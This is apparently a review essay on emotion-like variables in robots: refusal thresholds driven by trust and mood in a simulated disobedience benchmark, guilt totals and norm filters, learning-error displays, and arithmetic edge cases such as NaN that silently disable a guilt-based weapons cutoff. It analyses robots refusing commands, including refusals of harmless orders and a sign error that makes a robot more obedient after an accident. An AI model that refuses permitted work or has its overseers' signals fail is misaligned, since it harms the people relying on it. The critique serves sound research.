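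Taverner, Cordova and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relationship Between Emotions and Norms in Decision-Making Processes*, consider anticipated emotions alongside practical gain, the agent's image of itself and the image it presents to others. More inputs may make such agents decide more like people, but each one is another number that can outweigh a rule. Inputs other than emotions can also outweigh a rule. Berga (2026), in *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*, scores a character's possible actions in a game world by adding up several terms, including how well an action follows social norms. A character whose personal values favour an action strongly enough will choose it even if its norm score is poor.

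An emotion can also affect rule-following indirectly. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) use admiration to choose whom a machine learns from. When the machine sees someone do something admirable, it studies that person's traits. Admiration does not determine whether the machine obeys a particular order, but a care robot that came to admire a kind, hurried carer might also learn the carer's habit of walking into bedrooms without knocking.

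### A simulated robot that can say no

The most detailed test of a moving threshold comes from the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulated environment that Kuzmenko and Shvai released in a December 2025 preprint. A robot works with a human partner whose commands may be dangerous, such as carrying boiling oil near children. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, propose something safer, or refuse. It can refuse plainly, with a neutral explanation, with an empathic explanation, or with a constructive offer of an alternative.

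The robot receives only an estimate of the true risk, with random noise added. Asking for clarification halves the spread of the noise. The robot also receives its current refusal threshold, the partner's trust and mood, and a description of the partner's personality. The threshold starts at 0.5 and rises when trust or mood falls.

Trust and mood are predictions about the human, not the robot's own emotions, so the design is closer to a tactful employee than to a compassionate robot. The robot can change trust and mood only through its actions. Trust rises after a safe outcome or an explained refusal and falls after an accident. Mood improves after an empathic or constructive refusal and worsens after a plain one.

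To ground these predictions in data, Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, most of them in Ukraine and aged 18 to 24, to read ten short scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Each participant saw one of three responses to each scenario, chosen at random, and rated it from 1 to 7 on trust, safety, empathy and other qualities. The average trust rating was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused empathically, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative.

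Participants clearly preferred a robot that refused dangerous orders. But every order in the study was dangerous, so the ratings can't show how people react when a robot refuses a harmless one. Participants also never saw a plain refusal or rated their own mood. Kuzmenko and Shvai say they fitted the trust and mood effects to these ratings, but the ratings contain no direct evidence that a plain refusal spoils someone's mood.

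The study also supplied a target. The robot loses reward when trust strays too far from 0.70, since people can trust a robot too much as well as too little. That figure is simply the average of the trust ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. About a third of the responses that people rated were unsafe compliance. If the researchers had made it half, the average would have been about 0.58, and the robots would have trained towards a lower level of trust. (The 0.58 is an estimate from the published averages.)

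### What the mood threshold changed

Kuzmenko and Shvai compared four hand-written policies with one that a robot learned by trial and error through a standard method called PPO. Unsafe compliance is the share of dangerous commands that the robot obeyed with harmful results.

| Policy | Unsafe compliance | Refusals per episode | Share of refusals justified | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys everything | 70.2% | 0 | none | 0.16 |
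| Fixed risk threshold | 25.8% | 10.6 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Threshold moved by trust and mood | 25.9% | 10.7 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Rule fitted to people's ratings | 24.9% | 10.8 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Learned policy | 0.5% | 19.2 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Letting trust and mood move the threshold made no difference to safety. Trust rose from 0.26 to 0.42, but the policy with the moving threshold also chose between empathic and constructive refusals, while the one with the fixed threshold ignored the partner's feelings. The benchmark's formula adds trust whenever the robot explains a refusal. Since the two policies refused about equally often and caused about as much harm, the wording of the refusals probably accounts for most of the gain. The table doesn't include the obvious comparison, a fixed threshold with polite explanations.

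Both robots with thresholds also seem to have obeyed more than a third of dangerous commands, since they caused harm on about 26 per cent of them, compared with 70.2 per cent for the robot that obeyed everything. The learned policy was far safer, partly because it refused nearly twice as often. Its trust was 0.98 and the moving threshold's was 0.42, each 0.28 away from the target of 0.70, though higher trust counts as better throughout the published tables.

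The case for mood looks stronger in a second experiment, in which Kuzmenko and Shvai took inputs or actions away from the learned policy. They also ran stress tests with unfamiliar personalities, noisier risk estimates and other disturbances. (The full policy's figures differ from those in the first table because they come from a separate evaluation.)

| Version of the learned policy | Unsafe compliance | Refusals per episode | Unsafe compliance under stress | Refusals under stress | Trust under stress |
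|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 1.7% | 14.2 | 9.9% | 27.9 | 0.46 |
| Mood hidden | 3.1% | 9.5 | 12.0% | 18 | 0.29 |
| No clarifying or proposing alternatives | 5.0% | 13.0 | 12.5% | 19.3 | 0.36 |

Hiding the partner's mood from the robot nearly doubled unsafe compliance in familiar conditions and raised it by about a fifth under stress. Kuzmenko and Shvai conclude that mood is a key cue for refusing well. But the robot that couldn't see mood also refused about a third less often, and a robot that refuses less will usually obey more dangerous commands. One could separate the two explanations by adjusting that robot until it refused as often as the other, then comparing their unsafe compliance.

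The experiment also didn't fully hide the mood. It set the readings for mood and arousal to zero but left the refusal threshold, the partner's trust and the personality description visible. The program calculates the threshold from trust and mood, so a policy that sees both the threshold and trust could in principle infer the mood, except when clipping holds the threshold at its limit. The robot may have found this inference hard to learn, or it may have been affected by losing the arousal reading. Either way, the result is stronger evidence for the value of a direct mood reading than for the value of knowing the mood.

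Removing the options to clarify and propose alternatives lowered performance more than hiding mood did on most measures. On F1, a score that penalises both missed refusals and needless ones, the full policy scored 0.81, the one without mood 0.76, and the one that couldn't clarify or propose alternatives 0.46. For the robot at the bedroom door, this would suggest that a good way to call out "Are you all right?" should come before any emotions.

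Kuzmenko and Shvai also reduced unsafe compliance by adding a hard constraint that forbade the learned policy to comply at high risk. The rate fell from 1.7 to 1.3 per cent, and from 9.9 to 8.3 per cent under stress. They say in their abstract that this method eliminates unsafe compliance, which overstates their results. The robot probably still obeyed some dangerous commands because it had underestimated the risk.

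### Does a higher threshold mean more refusals?

Kuzmenko and Shvai's description of the threshold is contradictory. They write that low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold, "biasing toward refusal", but their fixed-threshold robot refuses whenever estimated risk exceeds its threshold. If the moving threshold works the same way, raising it makes refusal less likely.

Suppose that trust and mood each have a coefficient of 0.2, and that the robot puts the risk of a command at 0.6.

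| Partner | Trust | Mood | Threshold | If the robot refuses when risk exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting and cheerful | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | refuses |
| Wary and unhappy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.72 | complies |

The rule as written reverses the intended behaviour, which would matter most after an accident. If the robot drops a crate and trust falls, the intended design makes it more cautious, much as guilt does in Arkin's adaptor. Under the written rule, it would accept riskier orders from the person it had just let down.

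Changing two plus signs to minus signs would fix the formula, and the program may already do something similar. Kuzmenko and Shvai state the refusal rule only for the fixed threshold, so the code for the moving threshold could make the comparison differently. Their name for the threshold, "risk tolerance", fits the formula as written, because a robot that tolerates more risk refuses less. The code would show which comparison the program makes, but no public copy seems to exist, and Kuzmenko and Shvai invite contributions on their project page only "once the repository link is live".

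The results don't settle the question either. The robot refused 10.7 times per episode with the moving threshold and 10.6 times with the fixed one, so moving the threshold made little difference. Perhaps most commands were clearly safe or clearly dangerous, and few fell in the range where the threshold moved. If so, the sign error would have done little harm in the benchmark but could still do a lot of harm in a home where borderline commands are common.

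Three of the nine stress-test conditions make at least one coefficient negative, which reverses the effect of trust, mood or both. The stress-test averages therefore mix cases where an unhappy partner raises the threshold with cases where the same unhappiness lowers it.

Even with the signs corrected, it isn't obvious that mood should matter. Boiling oil is equally dangerous to children whether the person asking is cheerful or cross. The best defence of using mood is that low trust may be evidence that the robot has recently made a mistake, but the robot could count its mistakes instead of guessing them from somebody's mood. The intended design also makes the robot most obedient to the people who trust it most, and they may be the least likely to check what it does.

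### A standard that moves with the mood

The benchmark also uses the current threshold, together with the command's true risk, to label each refusal as justified or unjustified. In the example above, if a refusal is justified when risk exceeds the threshold, refusing the cheerful partner is right and refusing the unhappy one is wrong, although the command and the danger are identical. If the label runs in the intended direction, the verdicts swap but still depend on the partner's mood.

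A robot that judged danger perfectly but ignored feelings would lose marks whenever mood moved the threshold past the true risk. The test's design therefore partly explains why F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.76 when Kuzmenko and Shvai hid the mood. Knowing the mood helps a robot predict the label, whether or not it helps anyone stay safe. An empathic refusal also improves the partner's mood, so the robot's own behaviour can change which refusals count as justified next time.

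The policy with the moving threshold agreed with the label slightly less well than the policy with the fixed threshold. Its refusals were justified 86 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for the fixed threshold, and its F1 was 0.73 against 0.75. This is surprising because the moving threshold is described as the same one the label uses, so that policy should agree with the label better. Noise in the risk estimates might explain a gap this small, or the program might differ from the published formulas.

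The unsafe compliance measure doesn't have this problem, because it counts harm and doesn't use the threshold. It is the best evidence in the benchmark, although it leaves out dangerous orders that the robot obeyed without causing harm. The hand-written mood threshold did not improve this measure. When a learned policy was given mood as an input, there was less harm and there were many more refusals.

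### Emotion without authority

A designer who wants a robot to respond to feelings can limit what those feelings change. For a robot that refuses commands, the simplest way is to let low trust or a bad mood lower the risk threshold from its starting value but never raise it. The robot would then refuse at least as often as one with a fixed threshold. A sign error would also be easier to catch, since any threshold above 0.5 would reveal it.

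This works in the benchmark because every kind of refusal leaves a dangerous order undone. The care robot, by contrast, is ordered to stay out, so it can disobey only by acting. The emotion-free rescuers also disobeyed by acting when they abandoned an assigned person, which shows how much harm this kind of disobedience can do.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) instead proposes that a system use an emotion-like appraisal to judge what matters at the moment and whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent, while separate constraints determine what it may do. In Ferreira's example, a personal assistant receives an urgent work warning, a health alert and a burst of family messages about a school event. It puts the work warning first, unless the messages say that one of the children has been injured and is on the way to hospital. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments,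 so it is unclear how well this would work in practice.

In the care robot, compassion could then decide how quickly it reacts to the thud, whether it calls through the door, and when it phones a carer. None of these breaks the order to stay out. Permission to go in would come from a separate rule, ideally one the woman had agreed to beforehand. For example, the rule might let the robot enter if she doesn't answer within two minutes. If the compassion variable were too high, the robot would ask her some unnecessary questions through the door. If it were too low, the robot might never call out, so the two minutes should start at the thud rather than when the robot calls.

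## Can overseers read and verify an emotion variable?

An emotion variable that cannot make a robot break a rule may still help the people who oversee the robot. Software can log a single number at every step, a carer can understand the word "guilt" without reading any code, and an engineer can set limits on the number and prove that it stays within them. This is probably the best argument for emotion variables. The argument holds only if the number records the right things, people read it correctly, and the proofs apply to the program the robot runs.

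### A running total of broken norms

In May 2026, Batzorig and colleagues proposed a mechanical conscience that expresses the argument mathematically. Its guilt total and the filter that corrects the robot's actions both depend on a function that measures how badly the robot is breaking its norms at a given moment.

Each norm has a satisfaction score, *φ*, which is zero or more when the robot obeys the norm and negative when it doesn't. If a care robot must stay at least a metre from a closed bedroom door, *φ* could be its distance from the door minus 1, which comes to −0.3 at 70 centimetres. The deviation function adds up the violations:

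*Ψ* = Σ *α*ᵢ max(0, −*φ*ᵢ)

Here *α*ᵢ is the weight of norm *i*. If the weight is 2, the robot at 70 centimetres has a deviation of 0.6. Bringing the woman her medicine on time wouldn't reduce the deviation, because norms the robot obeys add nothing to the sum.

The framework also includes a "conscience score", which adds up the weighted values of *φ*, both positive and negative, so satisfying one norm by a wide margin can hide a violation of another. Suppose the robot breaks a privacy norm by 1 and satisfies a safety norm with 5 to spare, both with a weight of 1. Its conscience score is 4, which looks healthy, but its deviation is 1. If a carer could see only one of these numbers, it should be the deviation.

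The filter sits between the robot's control program and its motors. It takes the action that the program proposes, *u*_base, and replaces it with the action *u* that makes this sum as small as possible:

(*u* − *u*_base)² + *ηΨ*(*u*)

The squared term keeps the correction small, and *η* sets how heavily violations count against an action. The filter doesn't depend on how the control program works, so an engineer could attach it to a neural network that nobody can interpret.

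Mechanical guilt is the discounted sum of the deviations, with the deviation at step *t* multiplied by *γᵗ*. The filter does not use this sum, so deleting it would not change the robot's behavior. Its only value is in what people learn from it.

### Four agents in one workspace

Batzorig and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated agents that shared a flat workspace two units wide. Each agent headed for a randomly chosen goal, and their paths often crossed. Two agents broke a norm if they came within 0.15 units of each other. The researchers ran 200 episodes and compared four arrangements.

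| Norms in the filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Guilt (no filter = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Each agent's own norms | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
| Own norms and norms between pairs | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| All of these and a norm for the whole group | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

The full filter removed about seven-eighths of the near-collisions and lowered task completion by about five percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came from adding norms for pairs of agents. This kind of guilt variable records only breaches of norms that somebody has written, and an agent can satisfy every norm about its own conduct while standing too close to another. Someone who read only the agents' individual guilt totals could therefore have seen nothing wrong.

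The guilt value closely follows the near-collision rate. Both end at 13 per cent of their original values, a figure calculated here from the published results. Guilt was therefore an accurate summary in this experiment, but an overseer could have read the near-collision rate instead, which needs no explanation.

The test also didn't include another safety filter for comparison. Batzorig and colleagues list such comparisons, and trials on physical robots, as their next priority. They call guilt "directly auditable by human overseers", but they didn't ask any overseers to audit it.

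### What the total leaves out

The discount makes late violations count for less than early ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, a violation at step 100 counts about 0.6% as much as the same violation at the start. A robot that commits a violation of size 1 at step 0 and then behaves perfectly accumulates a guilt of 1, while a robot that behaves perfectly for 100 steps and then commits the same violation at every step forever accumulates only about 0.12.

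Discounting makes sense in planning, where a robot looks ahead from the present and cares less about distant events. A log looks back, and the same formula then gives most weight to whatever happened first. A better version would multiply yesterday's total by the discount and add today's deviation:

*G*ₜ = *γG*ₜ₋₁ + *D*ₜ

The persistent offender's guilt would then climb towards 20, and the reformed robot's would fade. (These figures, and those for the two robots above, are calculated from the formulas and are not findings of the paper.)

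Batzorig and colleagues also use guilt to define their long-term goal, "resonant dependability", a lasting mutual trust between people and machines. The system reaches it when expected guilt tends to zero over time. But deviations are never negative, so the published total can never fall. A robot that adds 0.3 to its guilt on the first step will still have at least 0.3 after ten years of perfect conduct. Expected guilt can therefore tend to zero only if every deviation is zero with probability 1. The fading version could meet the condition after a mistake, which seems closer to what people mean by regaining trust.

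A guilt of zero doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Batzorig and colleagues prove that the deviation is zero exactly when the robot satisfies every norm, but the proof assumes that every weight is positive, and their definition also allows zero. If the privacy norm had a weight of zero, the robot could enter every bedroom without adding to its guilt. Few designers would choose this, but a missing entry in a settings file could have the same effect. A startup check could prevent the program from running with a weight of zero.

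The filter can also leave part of a violation in place. Suppose a norm forbids any action above 0, the control program proposes 1, and the weight and *η* are both 1. The filter then minimises (*u* − 1)² + *u*, which gives 0.5. Batzorig and colleagues describe the correction as no larger than it needs to be, but in this example it is half the size needed. The filter never subtracts more than *η*/2 here, so it would reduce a proposed action of 10 only to 9.5, and larger violations receive proportionally less correction. Setting *η* to 2 would fully correct the small violation, but the large one would need an *η* of 20. The guilt total would at least record the violation that remained, which is useful.

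An optional version that adds a penalty for uncertainty creates a further ambiguity. The robot estimates how likely it is that its action is acceptable, and it accumulates guilt when it is unsure. If "acceptable" and "unacceptable" seem equally likely, the uncertainty is 0.5. With a penalty weight of 1 and no discount, two such moments add as much guilt as one violation of size 1. A carer who saw the total rise wouldn't know whether the robot had done something wrong or had only been unsure.

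The framework gives overseers one dependable control. Batzorig and colleagues prove that increasing the penalty on violations never raises expected guilt, as long as the robot follows the best policy for each setting. In their test, penalty strengths between about 0.8 and 2.0 struck a reasonable balance, and higher ones made the system too cautious. But the proof covers only the weighted total, so a stronger penalty could reduce collisions while allowing more intrusions on privacy, provided that the total went down.

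Most of these problems would disappear if the robot listed each deviation with its time and the name of the norm. The program has to calculate the deviations anyway. The guilt total could stay on the carer's screen as a prompt to open the list.

### A number taken from the learning process

A designer can also display a quantity that the machine already uses instead of inventing a separate emotion formula. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, did this for robots that learn by trial and error with help from a human teacher. Teachers often think that a robot that keeps failing isn't learning. The researchers found this belief in 816 statements by observers in an earlier study, such as "It didn't learn anything".

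A robot of this kind estimates how much reward will follow from each action. After acting, it compares the estimate with what happened. The difference is called the temporal-difference error:

*δ* = *r* + *γQ*(next) − *Q*(current)

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, and the two *Q* values are its estimates for the next action and the current one. The robot learns by adjusting its estimate in proportion to *δ*. The Insight signal is the average size of the last *N* errors, ignoring whether they were positive or negative:

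Insight = (1/*N*) Σ |*δ*|

Hilpert and colleagues set *N* to 5 and tested the signal on a simulated cleaning robot in an 8-by-8 grid. The robot earned 0.5 for cleaning each of two patches of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. They ran the simulation with five random seeds, for 300 episodes per seed.

The signal behaved as intended. It peaked during roughly the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards visibly improved. After the robot's behaviour settled, the signal kept rising and falling, by less each time, while the robot passed information about the exit back to earlier steps of its route. A teacher who watched only the robot's movements would have missed both periods of learning.

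Insight reflects how the machine works more accurately than most affect variables do, because its value comes directly from the error that drives learning. Unlike a remorse formula, it can't stop matching what controls the machine unless the learning program itself changes.

The name still promises more than the number delivers. Breaking a vase for the first time and finding the exit for the first time both produce an error of size 1, so the signal can't distinguish a disaster from a success. A single error of 1 among four zeros gives an Insight of 0.2, and so do five errors of 0.2 in a row. If somebody rewarded the robot according to the toss of a coin, its errors would never die away, and it would go on displaying Insight although there was nothing to understand. (These cases follow from the formula. Hilpert and colleagues did not test them.)

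The vases produced by far the highest average reading. The robot had learned to avoid them, so it rarely hit one, and its estimate for hitting one stayed inaccurate. Hilpert and colleagues compare the pattern to trauma but warn against taking the word literally. A teacher who knew only the name "Insight" might conclude the opposite, that the robot understood vases especially well.

Hilpert and colleagues recruited no new participants, and they leave testing whether teachers understand the signal to future experiments. They also warn that people may rely on the signal too much and think the robot is more capable or sentient than it is.

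### What people make of a robot's emotions

An earlier experiment did show people an emotional display based on the same error. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, Matarese and Sciutti (2020) had 23 participants teach a humanoid robot, iCub, to point at five balls in a particular order. They gave praise or criticism with a joystick. In one session, the robot just pointed. In the other, its face reacted to the error, it waved its hand hesitantly when it was unsure, and it looked at a ball before pointing to it.

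In the mechanical session, people began giving feedback about halfway through the robot's pointing movement. When the robot behaved in the more human way, they began earlier, while it was still looking at the ball. According to the paper's abstract, the emotional response made the robot transparent, but according to its conclusion, the gaze was enough for people to understand what the robot intended. A glance at the ball would show where the robot was about to point just as well if its face were blank. Because all three cues changed together, the experiment can't show that the emotions helped.

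Participants also rated the emotional robot as more able to feel pleasure and joy. This is a problem for oversight, since the robot had only a learning error and a face. In *EmoACT* (2025), people likewise rated a robot that often displayed emotions as more able to feel pain, pleasure and joy than a version without emotions. A robot that displayed emotions less often was rated below the version without them. People's impression of the robot's inner life therefore depended on how often it displayed emotions, which a designer can change without changing anything that governs its decisions.

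*The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) studied a small humanoid robot that adjusted its emotional expressions to the person it was talking to. For instance, it told people that the idea of consuming caffeine seemed disgusting to it. Participants gave its emotional reactivity an average rating of 29.1, compared with 22.3 for a less expressive version. The study also reports that participants attributed more emotions to the more expressive version, but this looks doubtful. The averages were 20 and 19.3, and the published test statistic would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.25, not the reported 0.048.

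People may not recognise the emotion a designer wants a robot to show. Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, showed 100 people ten short videos of Reachy Mini, a small robot that can make only a few expressive movements. The participants recognised anger, sadness and interest fairly reliably, but had more trouble with love, pleasure, disgust and shame. They were better at judging whether an emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, and how intense it was. Shame is one of the most important emotions for a moral machine to convey, so a written label is probably safer than a gesture.

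Verbal explanations have their own problems. *The Role of Emotion in Self-Explanations by Cognitive Agents* argues that simulated emotions could help software agents explain their behaviour, since people mention emotions when they explain their own. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019) tried this with children aged 6 to 14 who had type 1 diabetes, in *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*. The children spent two and a half to three months using a health app with a virtual robot that suggested tasks, gave tips and asked quiz questions. The robot alternated between explanations based on emotions, explanations based on its beliefs and goals, and no explanations.

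The children followed its task suggestions more often when it gave no explanation. Kaptein and colleagues found no other effect of explanations. The evidence is useful because the study lasted much longer than a laboratory visit, but it measured motivation rather than understanding. A child might understand an explanation and still not want to take a quiz, and an overseer may need an explanation to reject a suggestion.

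Researchers have mostly studied whether people can recognise a robot's emotions. *How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians?*, a 2024 review, covered 25 articles on expressive non-humanoid robots. Only six examined how the expressions affected people's thinking or behaviour.

A more direct experiment would be easy to set up. Researchers could show carers the care robot's compassion value after a thud, ask them whether the robot will open the bedroom door, and then let the robot act. Other carers would see a plain sentence instead, such as "I will go in after two minutes if she doesn't answer." The carers who saw the sentence would very likely predict the robot's action more accurately. If they did, the compassion value would be worth showing only if it helped with cases that nobody had written a sentence for.

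Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, give a further reason to prefer sentences. In their example, a hospital robot has enough power to resuscitate a patient but not to return to its charger afterwards. If other emergencies are likely, the calculation may favour leaving to recharge. A witness who saw the robot turn away would probably lose trust in it, however high the score for recharging. Baum and colleagues argue that many uses of AI require "more than naked numbers and probabilities". They propose ranked moral principles that restrict the robot's choice and explain it. A guilt value of 4.2 can alert a carer that something has gone wrong, but the carer needs the principle to argue with the robot's designers about it.

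### What a proof can cover

An affect variable, such as a robot's compassion, is well suited to proof because it is a stored value that changes by known rules, whereas human emotions are hidden. If the variable has only a few possible levels, a program can check every sequence of changes up to a chosen length. The guarantee that the helicopter's guilt variable can only take weapons away is a simple example of a property that can be checked this way.

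In *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, Brännström and Nieves (2026) developed a language for stating and checking more complicated properties. They apply it to the emotions of a person using a software assistant, such as one for depression support, to stop the assistant from steering that person into a harmful state. The same technique could check a robot's own affect variable, which would need fewer assumptions about psychology.

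One approach describes an emotion by four appraisals: how important the situation is, how attainable the person's goal is, who or what is responsible, and how much control the person has. Responsibility has four possible values and the others have three each, which gives 108 states. Sixteen of these have names, such as joy and guilt. The designer writes rules in the form "A forbids to cause B", meaning that if A holds now, B must not hold at the next step. A general-purpose solver searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one state to another without breaking a rule.

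Brännström and Nieves wrote one set of rules to promote pleasant emotions and another to promote useful ones, even if they are unpleasant. They tested both sets on every pairing of a named starting emotion with a named goal emotion, for a total of 512 runs with six actions in each plan. No run took longer than 0.046 seconds, so checking a system of this size is practical.

The results also show that a correct check can miss its purpose. In the model, an emotion counts as positive if its importance does not exceed its attainability, and the rules for pleasant emotions are meant to ensure this. Anger, frustration and shame could not be reached from any starting point, but guilt could be reached from all of them. The model defines guilt as high importance, high attainability, high control and responsibility for oneself, so it passes the test for a positive emotion. One of the published plans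 leads a user from anger to guilt, and its last step makes the user feel responsible. An assistant that followed this plan would satisfy the rules while doing something a therapist might well consider harmful.

The written proof has a more basic fault. Under the printed rules, if importance is high at one step, attainability cannot be low, undecided or high at the next. These are its only possible values, so a person who cares a lot about something has no permitted next state. In the proof, this counts as a case in which nothing can go wrong. The proof also omits the case where importance starts low and then rises. Suppose the person is in the state labelled "distress", where importance and attainability are both low. The printed rules let an action raise importance to high while attainability stays low. This moves the person to "sadness" and violates the property the proof was meant to establish.

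The published program reverses the direction of these rules. It forbids high importance at the next step if attainability is low now, which would rule out the move from distress to sadness. The program may therefore be safer than the text, but the proof concerns the text. Brännström and Nieves don't discuss this counterexample, which comes from comparing the published rules with the published code. The sign of the threshold formula in the disobedience benchmark similarly conflicted with its description. An inspector should ask for a proof that a computer has checked against the robot's actual code.

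Even a sound proof needs a good specification. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) shows this by separating verification from validation. In its example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient, who refuses it. The robot estimates the risk of harm from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high. The variable is risk, not an emotion, but a designer could use compassion instead and check it the same way.

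Dyoub and Lisi turned the rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram in which conditions lead to conclusions with a certain degree of confidence. They traced every path through it and found no missing links, contradictions, loops or duplicates in the 12 rules. They then compared the rules with a reference model meant to express what experts in the field expect. This comparison showed that the rules, despite passing the first check, left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine.

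They added the missing factor and tested whether the rules reached the required confidence. The rules had to give more than 0.70 confidence that the risk was high, and they gave 0.72. They also had to give more than 0.70 for trying again later, but the paper reports only 0.64. By the paper's formula, that result should be about 0.51, because two rules apply in turn and each multiplies the confidence by 0.8. Even if the robot were certain of every input, those two rules could produce at most 0.64. The designers would have to trust one of the rules more or lower the required confidence, and the Petri net can't show which change would be better for the patient.

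## What goes wrong at zeros, floors and ceilings?

Rules can pass every structural check and still give bad results when a variable is at zero, at its limit or has no value. Affect variables are often in one of these states. A care robot's compassion is zero until something happens, its guilt may stay at zero for weeks, and one bad night can push either to the top of its scale.

### Dividing by guilt

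In an invented example, a designer wants the care robot to enter the bedroom only when its compassion clearly outweighs its guilt about earlier intrusions. The designer programs it to break the order to stay out when compassion divided by guilt exceeds 3. With compassion at 0.9 and guilt at 0.4, the ratio is 2.25, so the robot stays outside.

On another evening, guilt is 0 and a faint noise has raised compassion to 0.02. The programmer has added 0.001 to guilt to avoid dividing by zero, so the ratio is 0.02 / 0.001 = 20 and the robot walks in. It has almost no reason to enter, yet its ratio is nearly nine times that of the robot with strong compassion.

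The small constant was only meant to prevent a crash, but when guilt is zero it also sets the threshold for entering. The robot then enters whenever compassion exceeds 0.003, three times the constant. If the programmer had set the constant to 0.01, the same noise would have given a ratio of 2 and the robot would have stayed out.

Multiplying both sides by guilt gives a rule with no division: enter if compassion > 3 × guilt. This can't crash, but the robot still enters when compassion is 0.02 and guilt is 0. Also requiring compassion to be at least 0.5 fixes both problems. Somebody then has to justify that second threshold, since at zero guilt the robot stays out at a compassion of 0.49 and enters at 0.5.

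The repaired rule also has a problem at the top of the scale. Compassion can't exceed 1, so once guilt reaches a third, no amount of compassion is enough for the robot to enter. A designer could instead let the robot enter when compassion minus guilt exceeds 0.4. The robot with compassion of 0.9 and guilt of 0.4 would then go in, and the one with compassion of 0.02 and no guilt would stay out. But subtraction assumes that a unit of guilt always cancels a unit of compassion, which nothing in psychology supports.

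Some published models of emotion divide by quantities that can be zero. Battaglino and colleagues' model divides each predicted emotion by the cost of the plan. When both plans cost 1, Max asked Mary for her chocolate, which scored 0.24, instead of stealing it. If the chocolate were within reach and stealing cost only 0.1, stealing would score 0.9 and Max would steal it. If stealing cost nothing, his joy and self-reproach would both be infinite, and the difference between them would be undefined. Criado and colleagues' driving assistant divides by the total probability of the consequences it foresees, so if it foresees none, its fear is zero divided by zero.

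Setting a minimum cost for every plan would repair the first formula, although the minimum would then decide how tempting the easiest plans are. For the second, a programmer could define fear as zero when the assistant foresees nothing. An assistant that had never considered the consequences would then look exactly like one that had considered them and found nothing to fear. (These cases follow from the published formulas, and neither group reports them.)

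### When no rule applies

Fuzzy systems can divide by zero in a less obvious place. Many of them turn the conclusions of their rules into a single number with a weighted average:

output = Σ *x* · *μ*(*x*) / Σ *μ*(*x*)

Here *x* is a possible output, and *μ*(*x*) is how strongly the rules support it. If no rule applies, *μ*(*x*) is zero for every output and the average is undefined.

Dyoub and Lisi calculate their care robot's risk score this way, using a Python library called scikit-fuzzy, which stops with an error when no rule applies. Rao (2016) asked about this error in *Error in Fuzzy control system*, a thread on the library's discussion forum. The developer replied that people had discussed adding a default value, but "I'm uncomfortable making assumptions". The engineering software MATLAB instead sets the output to the middle of its range and gives a warning, which users can turn off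 or upgrade to an error (MathWorks, *evalfisOptions*).

Whether the middle is a safe default depends on the scale. If a variable runs from −1 to 1, the middle is zero, which is neutral. If compassion runs from 0 to 1, the middle is 0.5, so a robot with no rule for the situation still gets a good deal of compassion. In the earlier example of a moving threshold, that much compassion was enough to send the robot into the bedroom, so a missing rule could have the same effect.

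Stopping with an error makes the failure more visible, but it leaves the robot with no compassion value in the middle of an emergency. In Rao's case, the error helped expose a bug. One rule in the posted script covered Rao's inputs with a strength of about 0.83 (calculated here from the script), although the error message suggested that the rules were too sparse. The developer found that rules with the same conclusion were overwriting one another, and reported a fix two days later. If the library had filled in a midpoint, Rao would have received a plausible number and might never have asked about it.

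The best repair is to write a rule for every combination of inputs, as Dyoub and Lisi did for their nine combinations of illness severity and mental condition. Their structural check looks for conditions that nothing leads to and conclusions that nothing uses. It would miss the gap if somebody deleted the rule for a moderately ill patient in a bad mental state, because both conditions would still appear in other rules. Counting the combinations would catch the gap, but the count grows quickly. Three inputs with three levels each have 27 combinations, and six have 729. A catch-all rule such as "otherwise, call a carer" takes less work, and the gaps won't stay hidden as long as the robot logs each use.

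### Zero times infinity

Arkin and colleagues gave friendly casualties an infinite weight in their guilt sum. Their helicopter's first attack had no friendly casualties, so the first term of its sum is 0 × ∞, which they count as zero.

A computer that follows IEEE 754, the usual standard for arithmetic with fractions, would instead return NaN ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) lists 0 × ∞ among the operations that produce NaN, along with 0/0 and ∞ − ∞. Almost any further calculation that includes a NaN also gives NaN.

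The helicopter's guilt would therefore become NaN after its first attack and stay that way for the rest of the mission. The published rule disarms the robot if guilt is greater than the maximum. But GNU's *Infinity and NaN*, part of the manual for a widely used C programming library, explains that a NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to anything, including itself. The test would always be false, and the helicopter would keep its weapons however many people it killed. Even a friendly casualty, given infinite weight to provide the strongest protection, wouldn't disarm it, because NaN plus infinity is still NaN.

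The published total and the demonstration, in which the helicopter did lose its weapons, show that the prototype avoided this problem. It may have skipped harms that hadn't occurred or used a very large number in place of infinity. But another team that implemented the formula as printed could run into the problem.

Whether the failure is dangerous depends on how the programmer writes the test.

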